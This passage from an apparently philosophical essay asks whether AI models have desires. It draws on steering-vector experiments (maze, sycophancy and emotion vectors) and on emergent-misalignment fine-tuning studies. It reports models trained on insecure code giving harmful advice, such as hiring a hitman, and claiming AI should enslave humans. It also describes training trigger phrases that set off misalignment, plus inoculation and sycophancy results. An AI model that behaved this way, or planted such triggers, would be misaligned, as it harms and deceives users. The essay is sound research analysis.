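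Alice's two units show why the prompts have to match in other respects. When she wants to send e-mail, the units are at (1, 1), or at (2, 0) if she also wants to see her assistant, and the average is (1.5, 0.5). When she doesn't want to send e-mail, they are at (0, 0), or at (1, −1) if she wants to see her assistant, and the average is (0.5, −0.5). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (1, 1), the pattern for wanting to send e-mail. But if she had wanted to see her assistant on exactly the mornings when she wanted to send e-mail, we would have subtracted (0, 0) from (2, 0) and got (2, 0), which mixes the two desires.

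There are also two ways to remove a pattern. Subtraction removes a fixed amount, whether or not the pattern is present. If Alice wants only to see her assistant, subtracting (1, 1) from (1, −1) leaves (0, −2), which doesn't stand for anything in our encoding. Ablation removes only as much of the pattern as is present. If v is the pattern's direction, scaled to length 1, ablation replaces the activations h with h − (h·v)v, where h·v is the sum of the products of matching entries. Ablating (1, 1) turns (2, 0) into (1, −1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged.

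If adding a pattern makes a network do something it would not otherwise have done, the pattern was sufficient for the behavior, given everything else in the network. This doesn't show that the pattern causes the behavior when it occurs naturally. Sophie the pigeon would peck if someone stimulated her cerebellum, but that is not why she pecks at red targets. If ablating a pattern stops a behavior, the network needed the pattern on that occasion, unless the ablation also damaged something else. If the behavior continues, the pattern may not have been contributing to it, or another mechanism may have compensated for the loss.

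Some other explanations are easy to exclude. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), the model always gives its most probable next word, so chance can't explain a difference between two replies. The experimenters also ran the model with the vector added at zero strength, to check that their setup wasn't changing the replies by itself.

### A network drawn to cheese and to a corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) used these methods on a network with two goals that can conflict. Other researchers had trained it to find a piece of cheese in a maze. At each step, the network receives a picture of the maze and moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes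 heads for the top-right corner.

Mini and colleagues tested the network in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a point they called the decision square. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Its choice between the two goals was not random, since they could predict it with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, such as the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The network was more likely to go to cheese that was close by, and straight-line distance seemed to matter as well as the number of steps.

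The experimenters then examined 128 channels about halfway through the network. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid, so there are 32,768 activations in total. In 11 of the channels, activations were high at the grid location matching the cheese's position in the maze. To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from a different maze. This changed the network's most probable move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different position in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same position.

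The experimenters could even redirect the network by setting just one of the 32,768 activations, in one of the 11 channels, to a high value. The network then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese that the experimenters hadn't found.

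Finally, they made two steering vectors. The cheese vector was the difference between the network's activations with the cheese in the maze and with the cheese taken out. The corner vector was the difference between its activations in a maze altered so that a path led all the way to the top right and its activations in the original maze. They tested both in 100 mazes:

| Edit | Effect at the decision square |
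|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Much less likely to go toward the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | No more likely to go toward the cheese |
| Add the corner vector | More likely to go toward the corner |
| Subtract the corner vector | No less likely to go toward the corner |

Each vector worked in only one direction. Subtracting the cheese vector removed something the network seems to have needed to head for the cheese, but adding the vector made no difference. Adding the corner vector was enough to strengthen the pull of the corner, but subtracting it didn't weaken that pull.

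### Removing a desire or hiding the cheese

Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze, although the effects differed in a few mazes. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. A desire for cheese shouldn't depend on where the cheese is, so the vector seems mostly to carry information about the cheese's position rather than the network's desire for it.

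We can stop an action by changing either a belief or a desire. If a colleague convinces Alice that her assistant is at home today, she won't go to the office to see him, but she will still want to talk to him. Subtracting the cheese vector is more like misinforming Alice than changing what she wants. This would also explain why adding the vector did nothing, since telling Alice twice that her assistant is at the office doesn't make her any keener to see him.

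Changing the single activation is like telling her that he is at the library. She goes there because she still wants to see him, just as the edit works only because the network tends to go wherever its channels locate the cheese. The experiment shows that an occurrent state that locates the cheese is a cause of the network's movements. The tendency depends on weights in later layers, which the experimenters did not change.

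The corner vector is a better candidate for something like a desire. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network represents how much priority to give the corner and that adding the vector raises this priority. But the vector came from comparing a maze that had a path to the far corner with one that didn't, so it may instead carry the information that such a path exists.

Even so, the maze network can help with Alice's question. At a decision square, the cheese and the corner favor different moves. Alice's situation is more like an earlier square, where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner are still the same. Suppose that the network moves right at such a square, and that it does so whenever its total pull to the right is above 0. Here are three ways this could happen:

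| What happens inside | Pull from the cheese | Pull from the corner | If we remove the cheese's pull | If we remove the corner's pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the corner pulls | 0 | 3 | Still moves right | Stops |
| Both pull | 2 | 3 | Still moves right | Still moves right |
| The cheese pulls and suppresses the corner's pull | 2 | 0, but 3 without the cheese | Still moves right | Still moves right |

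We can tell the second case from the third if we record the pulls as well as removing them one at a time and watching what the network does. Removal alone isn't enough, because the difference is that in the third case the corner contributes nothing until we remove the cheese. Andy Clark proposed asking whether Alice would have gone anyway. That test gives the wrong answer when an idle desire would have taken over from the active one, but we can get the right answer by recording what happens on the way to the action.

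This approach works only if the two pulls are separate enough to remove one at a time. In the maze network they seem to be, at least partly. When Mini and colleagues subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector at the same time, they got both effects, and they were surprised that the edits did not interfere. Yet the network is distributed, and it tracks the cheese in many places. Ramsey, Stich and Garon doubted that one state could be active while another was idle in a network like theirs. The maze network gives some reason to think this is possible in a distributed network.

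The cheese vector is more like a belief than a desire, but this matters less for Alice's question than it may seem to. Her desire to see her assistant can cause her to go to the office only together with a belief about where he is. If her belief that he was at the office didn't help cause her to go there, neither did her desire to see him.

### Traits and preferences in language models

Steering also works on language models, including for the kind of flattery discussed above. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) singles out *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), which looked for directions that correspond to character traits, including sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. To find the direction for sycophancy, researchers can tell a model to flatter in one set of prompts and to be candid in another, then compare its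 average activations as it replies. But a vector found this way might correspond to a habit of praising people, a wish for their approval, or just the idea of flattery, which a model also needs to write dialogue for an insincere courtier.

In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) also steered models toward traits, including one they call the "desire to create allies." For each trait, they used 700 yes-or-no questions to find the steering vectors, comparing activations for answers that fit the trait with activations for answers that didn't. They used another 200 questions to train a program that chose which layers to steer for each question, and 100 more to test the results.

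Without steering, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the two models tested, gave the ally-seeking answer an average probability of 81.2%. When the program chose three layers to steer for each question, the average rose to 97.1%. But when the experimenters steered the three layers that had worked best individually on every question, the average was 80.6%, slightly lower than without steering. That edit greatly raised the probability on questions where the model had been undecided, so it must have lowered it on questions where the model had been nearly certain of the ally-seeking answer. If the vector simply strengthened a desire for allies, it is hard to see why it would make the model less inclined to say that it wants them.

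Saying "yes" to a question about allies is also a very small part of wanting them. On the dispositional theory, a model with this desire would do what it believed would win it allies, such as offering help to those who might return the favor. Nelwan and Wicaksono say that their evidence is about answers, not behavior in general, and they note that a matching answer doesn't show that the model's explanation of it would express the same trait.

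*Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) measures what models do instead of what they say about themselves. When three models received programming tasks that named no language, they nearly always chose popular tools such as Python, and rarely C++. Adding a vector for a less common tool made them choose that tool much more often, and in one model the vector almost completely determined the result. The vectors causally influenced the models' choices, but those choices may not reflect a desire, just as a programmer may always use Python from habit without wanting to.

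The most detailed study of preferences comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which characters felt one of 171 emotions, 1,200 for each emotion. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text, since these had sometimes affected the results.

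Next they wrote descriptions of 64 activities and asked the model to choose between them in pairs. They used its choices to calculate an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess, for each activity. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, putting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. The model tended to prefer activities whose descriptions activated the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and to reject those that activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74).

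This didn't show that the vectors influenced the choices, so the researchers added a vector to the model's activations while it processed the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of these steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual chess rating scale, if the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, it would now choose the steered one about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" one. Across the 35 vectors tested, those that correlated most closely with the model's preferences before steering also tended to change them most (a correlation of 0.85). The researchers report that emotion vectors also affect how often the model is sycophantic.

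This is good evidence that the activations help cause the model's stated preferences. It is less clear that they are desires. Suppose a travel agent convinces Alice that a walking holiday would be blissful. She may now prefer it to a week by the sea, but only because she already wanted a blissful holiday. The researchers added the vector to the descriptions of activities, so they may likewise have changed how the model assessed each activity rather than what it wanted. We would then still have to explain why the model chooses activities it associates with bliss.

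*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) makes a related criticism. An emotion changes what an animal attends to, how fast it decides and what it is motivated to do. The paper argues that Claude's emotion vectors change its output without reorganizing the model in these ways. Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that the model feels anything, and say its "functional emotions" may work quite differently from human ones. But the criticism matters for desires too, since we expect a desire to affect many kinds of behavior at once.

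### The active state and the lasting one

If any of these patterns are desires, they are occurrent ones. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the words the model is currently processing. They found no activations that kept a lasting record of the AI assistant's emotional state, although the model can still use what it computed for earlier words. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compared vectors taken from different points in a text, across three models and four kinds of task. The most effective vectors came from points where the model was about to start or continue the behavior, not just from points where the behavior had appeared in the text.

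A standing desire would have to outlast the moments when activations are edited. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the model returns to its earlier behavior once researchers stop adding or removing a vector. If a model has a standing wish for approval, ablating the corresponding pattern would only mask the wish, as thick packing masks a glass's fragility.

This gives some indirect support to the view that there are standing desires. Suppose a pattern appears whenever a user shows the model their work, and the model stops flattering people when researchers ablate the pattern. Something lasting in the model must explain why the pattern keeps appearing. But it could be a wish for approval or a set of separate habits that all use the pattern, and we can't tell which by editing the pattern alone.

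### A handle or a cause?

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often conclude too much from experiments like these. They distinguish three questions about, for example, a model that refuses harmful requests: whether certain activations correlate with refusal, whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, and whether the model would have refused a particular request if those activations had been different. Evidence that answers one question doesn't automatically answer the next.

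A successful steering experiment shows that adding or removing a vector changes how often the model refuses, which makes the vector what they call a "control handle" on the behavior. It doesn't show that the model normally uses the same pattern to decide whether to refuse. The vector may mix several concepts, other vectors may work just as well, and the edit may bypass the model's usual computation, as the electrode did in Sophie's case.

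It is easier to investigate why a model flattered a particular user about a particular plan than why a person did, because we can give the model the same prompt again with one thing changed. Joshi and colleagues would reply that we still have to say what we are holding fixed. If we ablate a pattern and later layers compensate, the model's response may stay the same even though the pattern helped produce the original one.

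Researchers who examined 186 claims in 50 papers judged that about half could be read as saying more than the evidence supported. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten papers and found that none had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims. A second check, with two people reading 30 papers, gave a similar result.

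Some researchers, including Neel Nanda, reply that a method should be judged by whether it helps with a practical goal. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test is evidence about other situations only if it depends on something those situations share. An engineer who wants a model to flatter people less may be content with any intervention that works. But changing how much the model flatters people isn't enough to show that it acts on a wish for approval, because a person with no interest in being liked would also give more compliments if threatened.

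### When a story fits too easily

We could test a whole explanation at once to try to show that we have found more than a way to control the network's behavior. We might explain flattery by saying that a wish for approval and a belief about what the user admires combine to produce the reply. Researchers using a method called causal abstraction match each part of such an explanation with a part of the network. They then make corresponding changes to the explanation and the network and check whether the results still agree.

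*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. There are two pairs of pictures, and the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One way to solve it is to check each pair and then compare the results. Suppose both pairs match, and a network answers "yes." We then replace whatever represents the result of the first check with its counterpart from a run in which the first pair didn't match. If the network solves the task by comparing the two checks, it should now answer "no."

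Researchers found that a trained network failed this test when they matched each check with a group of units. It passed after they rotated the axes of the activation space so that each check corresponded to a direction. We did much the same with Alice's two units when we looked at their sum and difference instead of at each unit separately.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network fits any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping between them can be. They also tested language models on working out who receives something in a sentence. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, that person must be Juana. With a flexible enough mapping, the models fitted an algorithm for this task perfectly, but so did models with random weights, which had learned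 nothing.

This is possible because a complicated mapping can itself compute the answer from the names in the network's activations, then set the activations to values that make the network produce that answer. For a similar reason, Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's story about rocks that want to make people happy fits everything rocks do.

Geiger and colleagues accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which mappings we allow. They think we should decide this by asking what helps us predict the network's behavior in new cases. An experiment in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* supports this view. The mapping fit poorly when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in the sentences used to fit it. We learn little about how a network works from a mapping that works only for familiar names.

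*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that allowing only simple mappings, such as rotations, isn't enough to avoid the problem. Its main example uses English grammar, where the verb depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, but not on whether it is a man or a woman. Suppose one unit in a network is at −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", but no later part of the network responds to it. A second unit is at −1 for both, because both are singular, and the network writes "is" when this unit is negative and "are" when it is positive.

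Suppose a researcher studies the sum of the two units, which is −4 for the man and 2 for the woman. She runs the sentence about the man and adds 3 to each unit, which brings the sum to 2, as it would be for the woman. The second unit is now at 2, so the network writes "The man next to the counter are." Her edit has connected a unit that registers gender, but has no effect on the verb, to another that controls the verb. This can make it look as if the network uses the subject's gender to choose the verb, when it doesn't. Sutter and colleagues found such false causes in real language models, both in grammar and in adding two-digit numbers.

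The same thing could happen with a wish for approval. A model might represent a user's hope for praise without using this information, while a separate activation pattern might make its replies more flattering. A vector that combined the two would respond to the user's hopes and change the reply, as we would expect of a wish for approval. To rule this out, we would have to show that the information affects the replies in the unedited network.

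### Does behavior have to come first?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that we should look for desires inside models. Many researchers list the features of a belief, a desire or an intention and then search the network for a state that has them. Friedman and Duede consider such methods "too fragile" because different mental states can share the listed features. For example, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she says in court much as a belief would. We learn that it isn't a belief from how she acts elsewhere, such as when her client offers to babysit.

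Friedman and Duede give another example from research on how Claude writes rhyming couplets. A model planning to end a line with "hat" may also be influenced by the possible ending "cat." One philosopher took this as a sign that the model hadn't committed itself to "hat," as someone who intended to use it would have. They point out that people who have made a plan often keep another one in reserve. The model's activations don't settle which description is better.

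They would rather start from what models do in many conversations, varying the prompts, available tools, memory and training. They compare this with research on electric fish, which find their way in the dark by sensing electric fields. Scientists had been studying the fish with signals that covered the whole body. They realized only after watching the fish catch prey that such signals were mostly communication from other fish, and that prey affected just a small part of the field. When they tried signals like those from prey, they discovered a brain mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

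There is evidence that steering is fragile. *Under Pressure* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which a vector for being under pressure raised one model's probability of taking a shortcut from 51.8% to 58.7%. In a smaller model, a vector found in the same way lowered it from 15.8% to 11.8%. The experiment used only four prompts, so it doesn't prove much, but it suggests that we shouldn't trust the name researchers give a vector until we have seen what it does.

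Yet behavior alone can't always show which goal is moving a network. Two networks could move right at every square where the routes to the cheese and the corner coincide, even if one is drawn only by the cheese and the other only by the corner. We might tell them apart by what they do later, at the decision square, but a network can change which goal it pursues along the way. To find out what moved it at the earlier square, we have to look inside. Friedman and Duede don't object to this, since they think tools for studying a model's internal workings have a place, though not the main one.

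The two approaches work best together. Suppose researchers have found a pattern that makes a model praise weak business plans, and want to know whether it is a wish for approval or a habit of praise. They could add the pattern when the user has said that they would think less of the model for praising the plan. If the pattern is a habit of praise, adding it should make the model praise the plan more. If it is a wish for approval, adding it should make the model more critical, and ablating it should make the model less critical.

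## Fine-tuned language models: training history as a cause of later behavior

Steering can show that a pattern of activations affects a model's replies, but not how the model came to produce that pattern. To find that out, researchers can train copies of a model on the same answers in different settings. If the copies then behave differently, the setting helped cause the difference. The setting is a structuring cause because it affected the model before anyone sent the message that triggered the behavior.

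We could do this with the model that praises weak business plans. We would train one copy on flattering replies to users who asked for an honest opinion, and another on the same replies to users who asked for encouragement. Researchers have done something similar with insecure code instead of flattery.

### The same code in two settings

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with code, and the reply was code with a security flaw and no warning about it.

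Afterward the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code. It suggested that a bored user look for expired drugs in the medicine cabinet, and that a user fed up with their husband consider hiring a hitman. Another model scored its answers to a set of such questions and rated 20% of them misaligned, meaning roughly that they were harmful or hostile to people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

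They also fine-tuned a copy on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for code with security flaws, for example to teach a class. That copy did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did one trained on secure code. The replies in the two insecure-code datasets were identical, so the difference in behavior must come from the requests.

Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect of the training depends on the intention the replies seem to express. An assistant that slips a flaw into the code of someone who trusts it looks malicious, while one that gives a teacher a flawed example doesn't. Similarly, if two apprentice locksmiths practiced on the same locks, one in a classroom and the other in strangers' houses at night, we would expect them to learn different things about how to treat people.

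Two results count against the simpler explanation that the insecure code damaged the model's safety training. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned in the same way, and the effect also appeared in a model that had never had any safety training.

The form of the training text can matter too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found web documents about villains and domination that seemed relevant to the effect. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same material did. Perhaps a model learns more about how to answer people from an assistant that answers like a villain than from a story about a villain. But a model wrote the questions and answers, so their wording could also explain the difference.

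### A phrase that sets it off

Betley and colleagues report that fine-tuning can also produce a model that is misaligned only when a user's message contains a particular word or phrase. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained such a model on 6,000 insecure replies to requests that contained a nonsense string and 6,000 secure replies to requests that didn't. The model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions only when the string was present.

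This model's misaligned answer has both of Dretske's kinds of cause. The string is the triggering cause, and the training is the structuring cause because it connected the string to that kind of answer. We can't explain the misaligned answer by the weights alone, since the same weights produced the harmless answer another user got a minute earlier.

Training can also create unintended triggers. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on recipes. In one training mixture, 20% of the examples were fish recipes containing poison, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this mixture gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user said they were bored on a road trip.

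They then returned to the insecure code and asked the usual questions in two ways, once plainly and once with a cue that resembled the training examples. The cue was either a note saying that the request was for a class or an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python code. These are the percentages of misaligned answers:

| Training examples | Model | Cue | Without the cue | With the cue |
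|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | For a class | Near 0 | 7.1 |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4o | For a class | Near 0 | 0.3 |
| Secure code | GPT-4.1 | For a class | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary helpful replies | GPT-4o | Python format | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary helpful replies | GPT-4o | Python format | Near 0 | 0.4 |

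The first row changes how we should read the original experiment. At least in GPT-4.1, training with the teaching requests still produced a disposition to give misaligned answers, but one that shows in fewer circumstances. The model is like someone who learned to swear in the army and now swears only among soldiers. When the training requests have no teaching context, GPT-4.1 gives misaligned answers even without a cue, so the teaching setting affected what triggers the behavior.

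### One changed instruction

Tan and colleagues used a method they call inoculation prompting to teach a model one thing from a set of examples without teaching it another. In their simplest case, every example was a math question with an answer in Spanish and in capital letters. They added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to each example without changing the answers. After training, they removed the instruction and asked the model about other things. It replied in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model replied in Spanish and almost never in capitals.

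The method also worked on insecure code. When every training example included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the model still learned to write insecure code, but it gave far fewer misaligned answers once the instruction was removed. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked. A similarly worded instruction that did not mention the errors did not, so adding just any instruction isn't enough.

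Tan and colleagues think an inoculating instruction works by making the training answers less surprising. When a model gives probability p to the next word of a training answer, ordinary training pushes that word's score up in proportion to 1 − p. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises a Spanish word's probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the push shrinks to a ninth of its size. Training then puts little pressure on the weights to make the model speak Spanish in general, because the instruction already makes Spanish likely.

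To test this explanation, they first trained a model to speak Spanish whenever it received the instruction "You are Bob." They then used that sentence to inoculate the model against Spanish, and it worked about as well as telling the model to speak Spanish. A parallel test with a different name, and capital letters in place of Spanish, worked less well. The sentence about Bob has no ordinary connection with Spanish, so its effect in the second round of training depended on what the model had learned in the first. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) similarly found that a model's activations before fine-tuning partly predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions will be afterward. The effect of training as a structuring cause therefore depends on the structure the model already has.

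A request for flawed code also makes flawed code less surprising, so this explanation accounts for the teaching experiment without appealing to intentions. But it doesn't explain why surprising answers would make a model harmful. Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, and it too became somewhat misaligned. The instruction about being evil reduced this effect as well. They suggest that the model had somehow picked up malicious intent from the examples, but such tastes don't seem malicious.

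In *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a smaller model fine-tuned on unpopular tastes gave misaligned answers 5.88% of the time. Gupta and colleagues conclude that unusual training of any kind may produce some misaligned answers, and that researchers should subtract this background rate before attributing such answers to malice. They also rescored one set of answers in several ways and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which model did the scoring and how they treated borderline scores. Comparing rates from different studies is therefore risky, but the problem is smaller when one study scores both groups in the same way, as the teaching experiment did.

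Inoculation doesn't remove the unwanted disposition either. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Afterwards, the model nearly always said it was Hitler when given that instruction and almost never did without it. Some copies also said so quite often when given the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters", even though it means the opposite.

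*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back an inoculated behavior most strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to its state during training. Similarity in wording or meaning predicted the behavior's return less well. The finding is a correlation, as the study did not edit the states to see whether the behavior changed. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a variant of the method that used an invented word, and negating the instruction often brought out the behavior there too.

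### How small a change is enough

Ramsey, Stich and Garon couldn't tell which differences between Networks A and B had to do with fish having eggs. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because researchers can freeze a model's original weights and train only an added component, called an adapter. The adapter is then the only difference between the model before and after fine-tuning.

In the 2025 paper "Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment," Edward Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were then misaligned, and training a single adapter of the simplest kind was enough to cause the misalignment.

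An adapter of this kind, called rank-1, consists of two lists of numbers, a and b. If a layer normally turns its input x into Wx, where W is its table of weights, the adapted layer produces

Wx + b(a·x)

where a·x is calculated in the same way as h·v in ablation. Suppose that a is (1, 1) and b is (3, 0). If x is (2, 1), then a·x is 3 and the adapter adds (9, 0). If x is (1, −1), then a·x is 0 and the adapter adds nothing. So the adapter registers how much of one pattern is present and adds another pattern in proportion. It works like steering built into the weights, except that the amount depends on the input. In a layer with 5,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs, the adapter may alter all 25 million weights, but 10,000 numbers determine every alteration.

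Unlike the weights of many networks, a rank-1 adapter can be nearly idle, because it contributes nothing when a·x is 0. It may therefore be the closest thing in a real language model to a lasting disposition that we can locate and watch become active.

The adapter makes the difference between the two models, but it doesn't contain the misalignment. The causal basis of the misaligned answers also includes billions of other weights, which the model needs to turn the added pattern into a fluent recommendation of a hitman. Similarly, a railway worker can send a train to a different city by moving a lever a short distance, but the train still needs the track to get there.

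Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B with one rank-1 adapter, but found it less robust than earlier work had suggested. They fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model seemed to recover after about 40 safe examples and then to resist the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned again. Before attributing a behavior to what the training examples said, researchers therefore have to check that the examples didn't also differ in other ways, such as length.

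Turner and colleagues had also reported that the adapter's direction turned suddenly as misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues saw a turn in the first round of training but not in later rounds, so it isn't a reliable sign of the change in behavior.

### What differently trained models share

In another 2025 paper, "Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment," Anna Soligo and colleagues examined whether misaligned answers have similar internal causes in models trained on different data, such as bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) report in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* that Soligo's team found similar directions in separately fine-tuned models and could use them to suppress misaligned behavior across models.

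Haseeb and Tahir asked whether such models also use the same components. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads (components that carry information between words) by how far each pushed the model toward its misaligned direction. Three heads ranked in the top five in all three copies. If the rankings were unrelated, the chance of at least one head doing so would be about one in 1,000.

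They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with what the original model would have produced, and compared this with replacing random heads in the same layers. The percentages of misaligned answers were:

| Fine-tuned on bad advice about | Unedited | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Finance | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
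| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

Moving the outputs of the three shared heads from one copy to another restored between 59% and 119% of their usual effect on how strongly the model favored misaligned answers. The experiment used only nine questions. More than half of the medical copy's misaligned answers remained after the replacement, so the shared heads are only part of the basis, though an important one.

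Multiple realization seems to be limited in these copies, since three different training histories led to partly the same basis. One possible reason, from later work described in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), is that a general form of misalignment fits the training examples with less error and is more stable than a form limited to one subject. Training on different examples would then tend to produce the same general form.

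This is a problem for the view that networks with the same stored state need share nothing that could appear in a scientific law. We can now predict that if someone fine-tunes Qwen2.5-3B on harmful advice, certain heads will probably push it in a certain direction, and that undoing this will make its answers less harmful. This law is modest, but it applies to copies that nobody has trained yet. David Armstrong identified a disposition with its basis, and these three copies now have a definite candidate for that basis.

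All three copies started from the same weights, however, so their similarity may partly reflect that shared origin. Ramsey and colleagues were interested in networks with nothing in common but what they had learned. The best evidence about less closely related models comes from Vetter and colleagues, who studied four. Fine-tuning strengthened patterns that they linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and adding or removing single patterns could make the models misaligned or nearly normal again. It may be easier to describe what these models share by what the patterns represent than by the models' weights, much as a psychologist can call two people sarcastic without saying what their brains have in common.

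There is also some doubt about whether misalignment is one disposition. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 sets of examples and measured eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. For each behavior they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived users in 60% of tests before fine-tuning and 80% afterward, the shift is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, because the rate rose by half of the most it could have risen. Copies trained on the same questions with good answers barely shifted.

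The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning method reached too little of that model's unusual design. Averaged over the eight models, the insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's original questions, but it did make the models discriminate more. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of the eight behaviors.

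Two models with the same overall rate of misalignment may have acquired different sets of dispositions. A shared direction may underlie the dispositions they have in common, while other changes explain why one model lies more and the other flatters more.

### A want, a role or a bare tendency

Martin Davies's test is whether one cause lies behind many responses. The fine-tuned models do fairly well on it, since replacing five heads reduces misaligned answers to a variety of questions. This is some reason to treat whatever the heads carry as a cause and not just a summary of separate habits. It doesn't establish whether that cause is a desire. Gupta and colleagues list role-play, a rule of thumb that training rewarded, and a response to unclear instructions as alternatives to a real goal, and note that all of them can produce the same behavior.

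The evidence is a poor fit for the most obvious candidate for a desire, a wish to harm people. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code usually still refuse openly harmful requests, but a model that wanted to harm people would have good reason to help a user who was planning an attack. It would also have reason to hide its aims, yet these models' answers include open claims that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues describe the behavior as diffuse and not directed at a goal.

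The effect of the cues counts against a desire too. A change in a model's beliefs could change how it acts on a desire, but an instruction to answer in Python format gives it no reason to think that harming the user has become easier or more worthwhile. If its harmful answers depend on the format, they don't vary as we would expect if they came from a desire together with beliefs.

We could test this more directly by telling the model that a particular user always does the opposite of what it recommends. A model that wanted to harm this user would then give good advice, while a model with only a tendency to give bad advice would still give bad advice.

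Even good advice in this case wouldn't distinguish a desire from a role, since a clever villain in a play would change tactics too. The role explanation has its own evidence. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) discusses an account in which a language model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and later training makes one of them more prominent. Training on insecure code would then favor the kind of character who would write it. This account explains why the code's setting matters, since a teacher's helper and a saboteur may write the same lines, but it doesn't predict how consistent the resulting character will be.

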